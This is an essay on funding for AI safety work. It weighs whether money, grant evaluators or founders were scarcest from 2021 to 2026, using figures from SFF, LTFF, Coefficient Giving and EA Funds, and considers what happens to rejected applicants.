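Zvi has been a recommender in four SFF rounds, and he has gone from seeing a shortage of good projects to seeing a shortage of money. In the second half of 2021, the recommenders had $9.6 million to allocate. He wrote afterwards that any one of them, given control of all of it, would have returned a substantial part for lack of worthwhile projects. By 2024, he found "an abundance of worthy causes", and in 2025 there were even more good applications, many from organisations growing faster than the fund could support. After evaluating the 2026 applications, he said he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the round would have available.

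The money distributed through SFF also grew, from $19.4 million across two rounds in 2021 to an expected $34.92 million in 2025, which includes $0.59 million in early grants beyond the final recommendations. So in his view, the number of good projects grew faster than the money. An LTFF manager similarly recalled that when money was plentiful, the bar was much lower and there were far fewer promising projects.

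Zvi's view that money was short in 2025 is useful evidence because he was willing to say there was too much when he thought so. He saw a shortage even though the round recommended money for about 73% of the proposals it evaluated, which suggests that an acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether money is short.

However, Zvi's standards may have changed along with the applications. He says he didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising applicant in 2024 or 2025 and had to rely on rules of thumb. He also raises money himself. The first organisation in his 2025 guide for donors is Balsa Research, which he tells readers is his own and which works mainly on repealing a US shipping law.

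### Organisations, founders or evaluators

By 2026, several people close to the largest funder thought that something other than money was scarce. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog, argued that philanthropists wanted to give away tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but lacked people to find and check projects. He estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

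Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, objected in the comments that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million well. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving would need many more specialists to find such organisations when SFF's temporary recommenders do so within a month or two. Four of his five examples (Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell) would have received about $2.3 million between them in SFF's $15 million simulation. Other evaluators therefore also thought these four could use more money, though the simulation didn't test sums as large as his.

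Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation could still have a funding gap for four reasons:

- It wants money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, and that money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't reinvestigate every recipient every few months.
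- It is waiting for a renewal that staff have no time to investigate.

Only the last two are shortages of evaluators. The second depends on the bar, which a larger total budget might lower. The first is a shortage of money from everyone except the largest funder. This fits the claim in *SFF is very suboptimal* that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to focus on good projects it doesn't fund. An organisation can therefore be short of money while its main potential funder has plenty.

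Coefficient Giving's spending supports the view that money is not its main constraint. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone, it committed $352 million. It says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that it will keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Rejected applicants could easily mistake this selectivity for a lack of money.

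Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it advertised for recruiters to find those people and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. EA Funds also considers organisations and founders the scarce resource, but believes money can produce more of them. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether someone can run a pilot, and many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds believes its Transformative AI Fund could use several times the amount of its seed grant.

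Grantmakers disagree about whether evaluators are the scarcest resource. When Caleb Parikh announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, he doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He put more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important things that others underrate. One critic of Muehlhauser's post estimated that there was already one full-time grantmaker for every 28 people working in AI safety. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate probably left out many workers, and that it mattered less how many people were already in the field than how many could join with funding.

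Most of these people were asking for the thing they called scarce. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, EA Funds was raising money, and *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which calls grantmaker capacity a bigger bottleneck than money, promotes a platform for training new grantmakers. Their claims may still be true, and Coefficient Giving's rapid growth is stronger evidence than their appeals. Most plausibly, money for large, established projects was fairly plentiful by 2026, while small early grants and money from independent donors were still scarce.

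The hiring round led to a similar argument about acceptance rates. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, then told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500. A commenter took this as proof that there was no shortage of grantmakers. But 1,500 applications could include 100 suitable people or five, and Coefficient Giving has not said how many met its standard.

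### Why the amount requested is weak evidence

The total amount requested may overstate how much money applicants need, because they often have reasons to ask for more. After the 2021 SFF round, Zvi listed "ask for lots of money" among the things that would help an organisation get funding, though he did not recommend the practice. SFF's software at the time assumed by default that the value of money fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If a recommender stopped funding once the next dollar was worth half as much as the first, an organisation that could use $200,000 would get $100,000. If it persuaded the recommender that it could use $400,000, it would get $200,000.

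Requests also grow when funders have more to give. Coefficient Giving now encourages strong recipients to consider how they could spend more, including on computing and higher salaries. It recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research organisation, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. A rise in requests could therefore result from plentiful money. Many applicants also approach several funders, so adding up requests counts some needs more than once.

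Other needs never appear in the total because nobody applies for money to meet them. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that an applicant has to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and volunteer to run it, so even an important gap produces no application if nobody does all three. Muehlhauser gives the example of a credible scorecard for AI companies, one of dozens of projects his team wanted someone to start. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications.

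People may also decide not to apply because they underestimate their chances. When an LTFF manager posted the fund's counts for 2023, someone considering an application replied that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower, or about 2%.

### What happened to rejected applicants

The best evidence would be a follow-up of the projects that funders turned down, but no AI safety funder appears to have published one. If most of these projects found money elsewhere, the rejections did less harm than one might assume from their number, but the field may have lost good work if most stopped.

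One applicant to the LTFF waited so long for a decision that the project ran out of money and the applicant gave up, learning only later that the fund had delayed because it was short of money. A fund manager thought that applicants who withdrew had often found funding elsewhere, but neither account shows what usually happens.

Comparing applications just above and just below the funding threshold would be more useful than following up all rejected applicants, which would mix good projects with irrelevant ones. The LTFF's scores would allow this for 2023, when its threshold rose from 2.5 to 2.9. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have passed in June and failed in August. Comparing what funded and rejected applicants with similar scores had done a year or two later would show how much work the higher threshold prevented, and how often another funder paid for it instead.
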